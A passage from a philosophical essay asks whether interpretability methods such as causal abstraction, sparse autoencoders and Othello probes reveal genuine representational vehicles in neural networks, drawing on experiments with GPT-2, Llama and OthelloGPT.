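The conclusion that no group of units matches B₁ and B₂ depends on a limited search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried only groups of neighbouring units, and the 0.73 in the last column shows that they missed a better grouping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) later repeated the experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, choosing units one at a time to get the best accuracy, and units still generally did worse than rotations. Neither search covered every possible grouping, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion is probably right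 for these networks.

A part that stored the two left objects side by side would also pass the test for B₁, because copying both objects would also copy their relation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore searched within the part they had found for a smaller part that carried the first object, but accuracy was only 0.51. So the network appears to have a vehicle for the relation that isn't made up of vehicles for the objects.

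BERT gave the opposite result when they trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using a rotation, they found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a further rotation split that variable into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. A perfect score therefore shows that copying a vehicle has the right effects, but it doesn't settle what the vehicle represents, because several contents may predict the same effects.

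### Vehicles as regions and as operations

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to define when a network implements an algorithm. A network does so if researchers can translate its activations into new variables, using some permitted class of translations, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. When the translation is a rotation, a vehicle can be a region of activation space, as in Shea's account of clusters. In the two-unit example, the vehicle for "the left pair match" is the set of points where y₁ is 1.

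They also describe a case in which no region will do. Consider a second circuit that solves the puzzle in another way:

D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)  
D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))  
C = D₂

Here D₂ computes the whole answer in one step. D₁ records whether the left pair match, but nothing uses its value, so changing D₁ alone never affects the answer. One can still translate this circuit into the three-gate one by setting B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂). The translation is reversible, and every intervention on the three-gate circuit has a counterpart in this one. To reproduce the effect of setting B₁ to 1, a researcher must set D₁ to 1 and rewire D₂ to compute only same(A₃, A₄).

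Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle for "the left pair match" in this circuit can't be a set of states. If there is one, it has to be the operation of fixing D₁ and rewiring D₂. They think the circuit still represents the match, in a sense, when the left pair do match, because performing the operation would then leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged.

This is hard to reconcile with Fodor's view that a content can cause something only if a vehicle with that content is present. An operation that nobody performs isn't present in the circuit. The claim that it would make no difference is about how the circuit would behave, and a critic of inner vehicles could accept it. A classical theorist would do better to deny that the second circuit has a working vehicle for the left relation. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't really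 implement the first, but they say it concerns what makes a good explanation, and they keep their broad definition of implementation. Their position is consistent, but it means that implementing an algorithm, in their sense, doesn't guarantee having the vehicles that the classical view requires.

### Why error requires an imperfect match

Harding's third test requires that a representation could be wrong. Suppose a network handles every pair correctly except one oval and circle, which it treats as a match, so it sometimes gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that its vehicle for B₁ misrepresents the two shapes as the same.

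However, a slightly more complicated circuit fits this network perfectly. It replaces B₁ with a variable that is 1 if the left objects match or if they are that oval and that circle. Under this circuit, the internal state was correct and the network followed its algorithm exactly. The state was mistaken only if there is a reason to prefer the three-gate circuit despite its worse fit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler description. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simpler circuit describes what the network is being corrected towards. Simpler algorithms may also predict behaviour better in general. The first reason gives more support to realism about content, because whether a system corrects an error doesn't depend on who is explaining it. Training corrects errors in this way, but it usually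 ends before anyone studies the network, so a realist who relies on it has to appeal to the network's history.

Some interpretability researchers respond differently to an imperfect match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how the language model GPT-2 adds three numbers, and proposes joining several algorithms into one that uses different steps for different inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates inputs for which the proposed algorithm holds from those for which it doesn't. Both methods can make an explanation more accurate, but they also leave fewer cases that can count as misrepresentation, because the oval and circle would be assigned to another algorithm or placed outside the scope of the first one.

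The deflationist can use this to argue that whether the network made an internal error depends on which description a researcher finds useful. Williams and colleagues welcome causal abstraction partly because it allows different descriptions for different purposes. A realist needs those purposes to belong to the network or its training, not to the researcher. Facts about error correction are the best candidates so far for grounding them there.

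### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Causal abstraction faces a more basic problem if it allows any mapping. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on simple theories of computation, nearly any physical system implements nearly any program, because someone can map the system's states onto the program's. Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations, including under conditions that never occur. Interchange interventions test for such relations, so they might seem to solve the problem.

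Sutter and colleagues proved that they don't. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some mapping. Because the activations still contain all the information about the input, an unrestricted mapping built with the algorithm in mind can identify the input and assign the values the algorithm's variables should have. When a swap changes those values, the mapping can send the new values to a pattern of activations that produces the required answer.

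Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such mappings by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend activation space as well as rotate it. On the same-or-different puzzle, the reversible network gave nearly perfect accuracy for the two relations in all three layers, including the third, where rotations had failed. It also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights that had never learned the puzzle.

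The language models' task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

In practice, bent mappings didn't make every algorithm fit. For the algorithm that passes along only the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%. The mapping could reach over 99% on a set of 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% on the full set of 1.28 million, probably because the mapping was too small to learn the complicated function that the theorem describes. Still, the results for random networks show that high accuracy alone is poor evidence of vehicles. It would be absurd to say that an untrained network has a vehicle for the sameness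 of two shapes, so when such a network passes, its accuracy must come mostly from the mapping.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. If implementing an algorithm only means that someone could use it as a guide to control the network, then networks do implement a great many algorithms. They add that most of these algorithms explain very little. A vehicle theorist can agree, but then needs to say which mappings reveal vehicles.

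### Which mappings to allow

Interventions can distinguish networks that behave almost identically when the permitted parts are fixed in advance, so the triviality comes from the freedom to choose the mapping. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. One run, with 99% accuracy, carried the answer to a task in a single attention head, while another, with 97% accuracy, carried it in five.

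The most popular restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. The restriction also has some basis in how networks work, because every unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of activations. A network can therefore read a direction in one step, whereas a curved region takes more processing. In the language models Sutter and colleagues studied, rotations also became more accurate during training, roughly as the models learned the task, while the most flexible mappings were nearly perfect from the start. They found this suggestive but couldn't explain formally why it should favour linear mappings.

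The search for a rotation can fail, which makes its successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. The best rotations produced the expected answer on 1.6% of new problems in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. But a success can also be trivial. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried their method on random networks and found no gain when the hidden layer was small. Accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there were many more random directions to search.

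Strictly requiring vehicles to be linear would also exclude some real ones. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so that no fixed set of directions separates the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training produces linear directions, but notes that in real networks these directions seldom line up perfectly across contexts. Linearity is therefore a sensible first guess when looking for vehicles, but a poor way to define them.

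Another possible restriction is that a swap should leave the network in a state it could reach by itself. In the two-unit example, copying y₁ gives (0, 0), the network's normal state when both pairs differ, but copying h₁ gives (−0.6, 0.6), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common methods, including learned rotations and the method behind the experiment on where Alice and Bob live, often create unnatural states. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and if that pathway happens to give the expected answer, the result falsely confirms the hypothesis. Grant and colleagues don't claim that this happened in the earlier experiments, but the possibility is a reason to check.

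The best-motivated restriction is that a mapping must work for new inputs. A child who uses the three-gate circuit to solve the puzzle with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, once she can tell the two directions apart. An algorithm that predicts this explains more than one that only fits past behaviour. Sutter and colleagues found some evidence that this restriction works. When they fitted a bent mapping to sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, it failed on the random language model but was perfect on the trained one. A rotation also did reasonably well on the trained model.

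Inputs can be new to different degrees, though. The random network's score of over 80% on the puzzle was also on new inputs, but these were random objects of the same kind as before. The bent mapping had probably learned to compare objects itself, so it could handle new ones without the network's help. A good test therefore needs an untrained network as a control, as well as new inputs. Sutter and colleagues doubt there is a principled way to trade a mapping's simplicity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case. But even if researchers choose the test inputs, they don't choose whether a mapping works on them, or whether it works only in the trained network. The realist can therefore appeal to something firmer than convenience, although two mappings could both pass the test and still divide the network into different vehicles.

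## Feature directions found by sparse autoencoders

Causal abstraction suited the same-or-different puzzle because psychologists had already proposed an algorithm, but for most of what a language model does, nobody knows what algorithm to propose. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, which don't require such a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few feature directions. Some researchers hoped that these directions would be the model's true parts, which would make them separable vehicles.

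### Why a layer can hold more features than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide into two claims. One is that each property a language model represents has its own line in activation space. The other is that the model's state at any moment is a sum of a few of these properties:

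x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The activation x is written as a sum of fixed directions v, each multiplied by the strength f of one property. On most inputs, f is zero for most properties. The sum can have many more terms than x has dimensions, as long as the directions are nearly orthogonal.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this kind of storage in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their small network squeezes a list of features f into fewer units and then tries to recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the formulas:

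x = Wf  
f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The table WᵀW shows how much each feature leaks into the reading of every other. For the three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example, its rows are

(1, −½, −½), (−½, 1, −½), (−½, −½, 1)

If the directions were orthogonal, every off-diagonal entry would be zero. ReLU fully removes the leaks only when one feature occurs alone. When all three occur together, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), as if none were present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, two or more occur together with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is half of all inputs when p is 50%, but only about 0.03% when p is 1%. Elhage and colleagues' network accordingly stored more features as they became rarer,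 and the feature directions formed shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons.

Three directions in a plane can't be nearly orthogonal, so the leaks in this example are unusually large. In the 768 dimensions of the small version of GPT-2, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.04. If 64 other features were active at strength 1, their leaks would usually add up to only about 0.3, and a negative constant in b could remove most of the false readings.

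### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list f when nobody knows W. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training makes as small as possible:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec  
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The function σ prevents negative strengths. The first term of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original activation, and the second penalises lists with many active features. In the simplest version, S(f) is the sum of the strengths. Another common version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Each column of W_dec is a feature direction, and together the columns form the autoencoder's dictionary.

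The penalty matters because the reconstruction alone doesn't determine f. Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions in the plane. The activation (1, 0) is the first direction at strength 1, but it is also the first at strength 2 plus the other two at strength 1 each. Both lists of strengths reconstruct it perfectly, but they sum to 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the first.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, including a well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, this feature responds to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the researchers turned up the feature's strength, the model's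 replies began to focus on the bridge.

The direction's response to pictures is good evidence that it represents the bridge and not just a string of letters, and the steering result is what we would expect if it does. But steering shows only that the direction can make the model mention the bridge. The model might normally use a slightly different direction, or several, and another autoencoder might have divided the same activations differently.

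### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different features, although they should learn the same ones if features are the model's real parts. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common when the autoencoders differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a full list of the features the model uses.

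Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features fail to come back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. All 96 received the same activations in the same order. For each feature in one autoencoder, the researchers looked for a match in each of the other 95, and estimated its chance of reappearing:

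p = (number of autoencoders with a match) / 95

The researchers counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders (91 or more), and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (four or fewer).

The average p was about 75%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, though another table in the same paper lists 45% and 8% for this layer. Chance matches are very unlikely in 768 dimensions, but the cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions, and at that angle the projection of one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

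Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "no longer" or to grammatical and semantic categories such as reflexive pronouns. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and the word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features but 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

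To test how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

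When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so the stability in the trained model is not just a product of the method. This is fairly strong evidence that training gave GPT-2 some structure that different autoencoders can find.

The share of stable features depends on the autoencoder. An autoencoder with the simple penalty had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones at a sparsity similar to TopK's, but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training reduced TopK's unstable share to about 8% but no further. The researchers also built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most across several dictionaries. After brief training, it did nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, but the training turned some of its features towards directions that recur less, which suggests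 that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Different axes for the same region

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could belong to one of many equally good descriptions of the same activations. In the plane, for example, suppose one autoencoder's dictionary has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another's has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other dictionary, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. Yet both dictionaries can reconstruct every point in the plane. The point (1, 0) is a single feature in the first dictionary and the sum of the features at 60 and 300 degrees in the second.

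Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features span mostly the same subspace from run to run, even though their individual directions change. Unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones, and the main axes of one autoencoder's unstable features also account well for the unstable features of the others.

The researchers tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time. Features in the plane each had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the autoencoders recovered much of the plane's structure.

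This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable features effectively span 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random direction would have more than half of its squared length inside a subspace that large, so overlap between such subspaces is weaker evidence than overlap between planes. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

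A shared region might also make stable features look more stable than they are, because in a crowded region almost any feature would have some neighbour within 46 degrees. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on the small language model Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They had expected isolated features to be stable, but features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often. The matches were real in at least one respect, since a stable feature and its match were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. For the second-best match, the correlation was close to zero. Lim and colleagues didn't compare the features' effects, which can differ even when two features respond to the same tokens.

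Stability in their results also depended heavily on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. When the limit was 64, 64% of features were stable. When it was 256, only 3% of all features were stable, or about 16% of those that were ever meaningfully active.

A vehicle theorist can therefore reasonably treat stable features in GPT-2 as candidates for separable vehicles. For unstable features, the region they share is a better candidate. That region can carry contents, but if every set of axes describes it equally well, there is no reason to single out one direction within it as a vehicle.

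### Blue squares and Einstein

The size of the dictionary also affects what its features mean. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the same square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

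"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests autoencoders trained mostly on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. It examines whether any dictionary is a "canonical" set of features, meaning that the set is unique and complete and its features can't be broken down further. It checks for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. The larger dictionaries also contained features that mainly repeated or combined those of smaller ones.

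Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another to check whether features could be broken down. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into a sum of directions that included science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. This second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so such parts may not fully account for many features. Still, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

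The classical view requires complex vehicles to have parts, and this result identifies parts of the Einstein feature. But they aren't arranged in any way, so they resemble a list of associations more than a sentence. The analysis also doesn't show that the model uses them. If later layers respond to "German" in the same way whether it comes with Einstein or with a car, that direction is a good candidate for a part. If they respond only to the total, the decomposition describes the dictionary more than the model. Comparing dictionaries can't show which is true, but interventions on GPT-2 could help.

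### Convincing explanations from random models

Researchers usually decide what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it, or by having a language model do this. They score the explanation by whether it helps a language model recognise where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for larger models. Only a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred scored near chance.

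A likely explanation is that text is sparse, because any particular word occurs rarely, and a random network preserves much of this sparsity. The features of random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that training produced more abstract categories.

So a feature can be easy to explain without being something the model learned. The same problem arose with nonlinear mappings, which can find an algorithm in a network that never learned the task. Stability across seeds is a better test because it collapsed in the random GPT-2, even though explanations of that model's features could still score highly.

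### Features with more than one dimension

Even a feature that recurs every time may be only part of a larger vehicle. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might be independent, while dog breeds exclude one another. They grouped similar directions in autoencoder dictionaries and found planes in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle. By their measures, these circular features were among the least reducible.

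The researchers then tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers changed the position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day.

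Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent curved structures of this kind. An autoencoder could use a small fixed group of features that spans the space containing the curve, all active at every point, or it could use features that each cover a short stretch of the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an inefficient mixture of the two, which they call dilution. For the years of the twentieth century, many features each covered either one decade or the years ending in a particular digit, and reconstructing a curve took far more features than its space has dimensions.

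Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why dictionaries differ between seeds, since there are many ways to cover the same curve. It would also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, because pushing an activation along a single direction can move it off the curve. They recommend interpreting groups of features together. They find these groups by looking at which features tend to be active together and which exclude one another, since features that belong to one curve needn't point in similar directions.

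Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence that the points between the days on the weekday circle represent anything, which weakens the case for treating the whole circle as the vehicle. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day also changed the model's estimate of an hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

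When a prompt made two days equally likely, most activations stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. The researchers concluded that the circle consists of seven separate spokes.

This brings the weekdays closer to the linear picture. Each day has a direction, and the distance from the centre seems to reflect how strongly the text indicates that day. But neighbouring directions are only about 50 degrees apart, so a change along one also changes the readings of others. The weekdays could therefore count as seven partly overlapping vehicles, or as one plane with seven regions, much like Shea's clusters. The model's arithmetic doesn't clearly favour either description. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which Llama reasons about such cycles using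 ordinary base-10 addition.

### Does full access remove vehicle indeterminacy?

Neuroscientists have similar trouble finding the vehicles of memory. An engram is a change in the brain that retains something learned and helps with recalling it later. Some models place engrams in molecules, others in synapses (the connections between neurons), and others in groups of neurons. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Caitlin Mace argues that two separate problems make it unclear what the vehicle is.

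The first problem, which she calls vehicle indefinity, is that a candidate vehicle has no clear boundary. A researcher who adds neurons to a group may have described the same vehicle more accurately or picked out a new one. In practice, where researchers draw the boundary often depends on the precision of their measuring equipment. The second problem, vehicle disjunctivism, is that there are several candidates and researchers can't tell which is the real one. An experiment that changes a group of neurons also changes their synapses and molecules, and nobody can hold these constant in a living brain.

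A researcher can read every number in an artificial network, change one, freeze the others and run the same input again. This removes much of the second problem. For example, Gupta and colleagues compared changes of equal size inside and outside the plane of the weekdays, which would be extremely hard to do in a brain.

But "holding everything else fixed" is ambiguous when directions overlap. Suppose the first two of the three directions in the plane are both present at strength 1, so each has a reading of ½. If a researcher adds another unit of the first, its reading rises to 1½ and the second's falls to 0, so changing one feature in the dictionary changes both readings. Full access to the network gives the researcher all the numbers, but it doesn't determine which combinations of them are the variables.

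The problem of boundaries also remains. Mace argues that scientists can show something is a vehicle only by identifying it again with different tools and in different brains. The 96 autoencoders are an unusually clean test of this kind, because all were trained on GPT-2 and only the tool varied. About half of the features were identified again, but the proportion depended on the matching threshold and the type of autoencoder. This resembles Mace's complaint about equipment, with the sparsity setting and dictionary size in place of the electrode.

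Mace describes both problems as gaps in knowledge, and recommends pragmatism about vehicles in the brain. Researchers know GPT-2's weights but still know little about which patterns its later layers use, and experiments can fill that gap. If they filled it and two ways of dividing the network still explained its behaviour equally well, facts about the network would justify pragmatism, because no further discovery could favour one division. That would be a serious problem for Fodor, who needs one division to be correct. Current evidence doesn't show that networks are like this throughout, since the stable features were much easier to identify again than the unstable ones.

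In a discussion of her essay, Mace agreed that causal organisation provides much of the explanation, and suggested that talk of representation helps connect that organisation to the outside world. A deflationist would say much the same about feature directions. The stability of these directions doesn't rebut the deflationist's view, because a causal part with no content could also be stable.

### Several kinds of vehicle in one model

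Mallory's pluralism is another response to having too many candidate vehicles. If directions, distances and weights carry different contents, there is no need to choose one as the real vehicle. He compares this to natural language, in which words refer to objects, sentences have truth conditions, and other devices mark whether a speaker is asking or asserting.

Vehicles can also differ in format. Some are nominal, so the relations among them don't correspond to relations among the things they represent. The arbitrary numbers that some systems assign to word fragments are an example. Others have an analogue format, in which similar vehicles represent similar things. In NETtalk, for example, similar consonants had similar patterns. For structural representation, the system must also compute with the relations among the vehicles.

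Attention heads do so by calculating a score for each pair of positions in a text:

score = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are tables of weights. If the first product is (2, 1) and the second is (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the second product is (3, 0) at another position, the score there is 6, so the head gives that position more weight. The score measures a relation between the two vectors, though it depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress a text into one running vector and have no operation that compares the vectors for two words.

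The autoencoders described above reconstruct the activation at one position at a time, so they can find the components of a relation between two words but not the relation itself. Attention scores don't depend on the axes a researcher uses to describe the activations, so the instability of individual features is not an objection to treating a relation as a vehicle.

Mallory's pluralism is a plausible account of what kinds of vehicle there are, and his requirement that some operation use each of them keeps the list from growing without limit. It resolves Mace's second problem when the candidates carry different contents, but not when they seem to carry the same one, as when a fact stored in the weights also appears in the activations whenever the model recalls it. It would help there only if lasting knowledge and passing thoughts count as different kinds of state. Pluralism also doesn't settle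 where one vehicle ends and the next begins within each kind. Researchers who use parameter decomposition, a rival method that divides up the weights instead of the activations, have to draw such boundaries too.

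## The Othello network and whether its board states have content

A network trained on a board game is easier to check than a language model because the moves so far determine exactly what is on the board, whereas researchers seldom know in advance what a direction inside a language model should stand for. Networks trained on Othello are among the clearest examples of an internal vehicle, so they are a good case for asking whether a vehicle, once found, has any content.

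### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and the legal moves at any point depend on which colour occupies each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It started with random weights and never received the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the network hadn't memorised whole games, they trained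 another one without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, but it stayed above 25% on the random network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may compute the board state rather than read it from the network. The random network is a partial control for this, since it also preserves some information about the moves, but that information might just be harder for the probe to use.

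Interventions gave better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the changed board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list counted as two errors, because it took the place of a legal one. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

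### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong property. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy.

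Colour was so much harder for a linear probe to recover because it depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Black discs therefore occur at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These pairs are opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe can't recover colour from m and t even if both are easy to read. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe may well have done this multiplication itself, though that is much less than computing the whole board.

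Other evidence suggests that the mine/yours scheme belongs to the network and not to the probe. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. The interventions also became much simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.723 without the intervention. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" vector, the average was 0.02 errors per board.

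A high probe score can still be misleading if the property is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applies this calculation to a different measure of fit, but it also works for accuracy. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, which sets the floor. The full list of moves determines the board, so the ceiling is 100%. Nanda and colleagues' probe for "mine" and "yours" is 99.6% accurate, so it recovers 37.8 of the 38.2 percentage points between floor and ceiling, or 99%. The best linear probe for colour, at 75% accuracy, recovers about 35%. A stricter floor would be the accuracy someone could reach from the moves without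 working out any captures. Even if that floor were as high as 90%, Nanda and colleagues' probe would still recover 96% of the remaining gap.

### One board or many local rules

The network could compute an accurate board with a compact procedure or with a large collection of special cases. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) favour the second explanation. They found, for example, a rule that applies when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

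Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of moves to squares outside the centre of the board. A move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules matter, although the network usually had some other way to predict the move.

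Readers of Lin and colleagues' post objected that local rules can still add up to an algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. Another reader pointed out that the natural method, which updates the board after each move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

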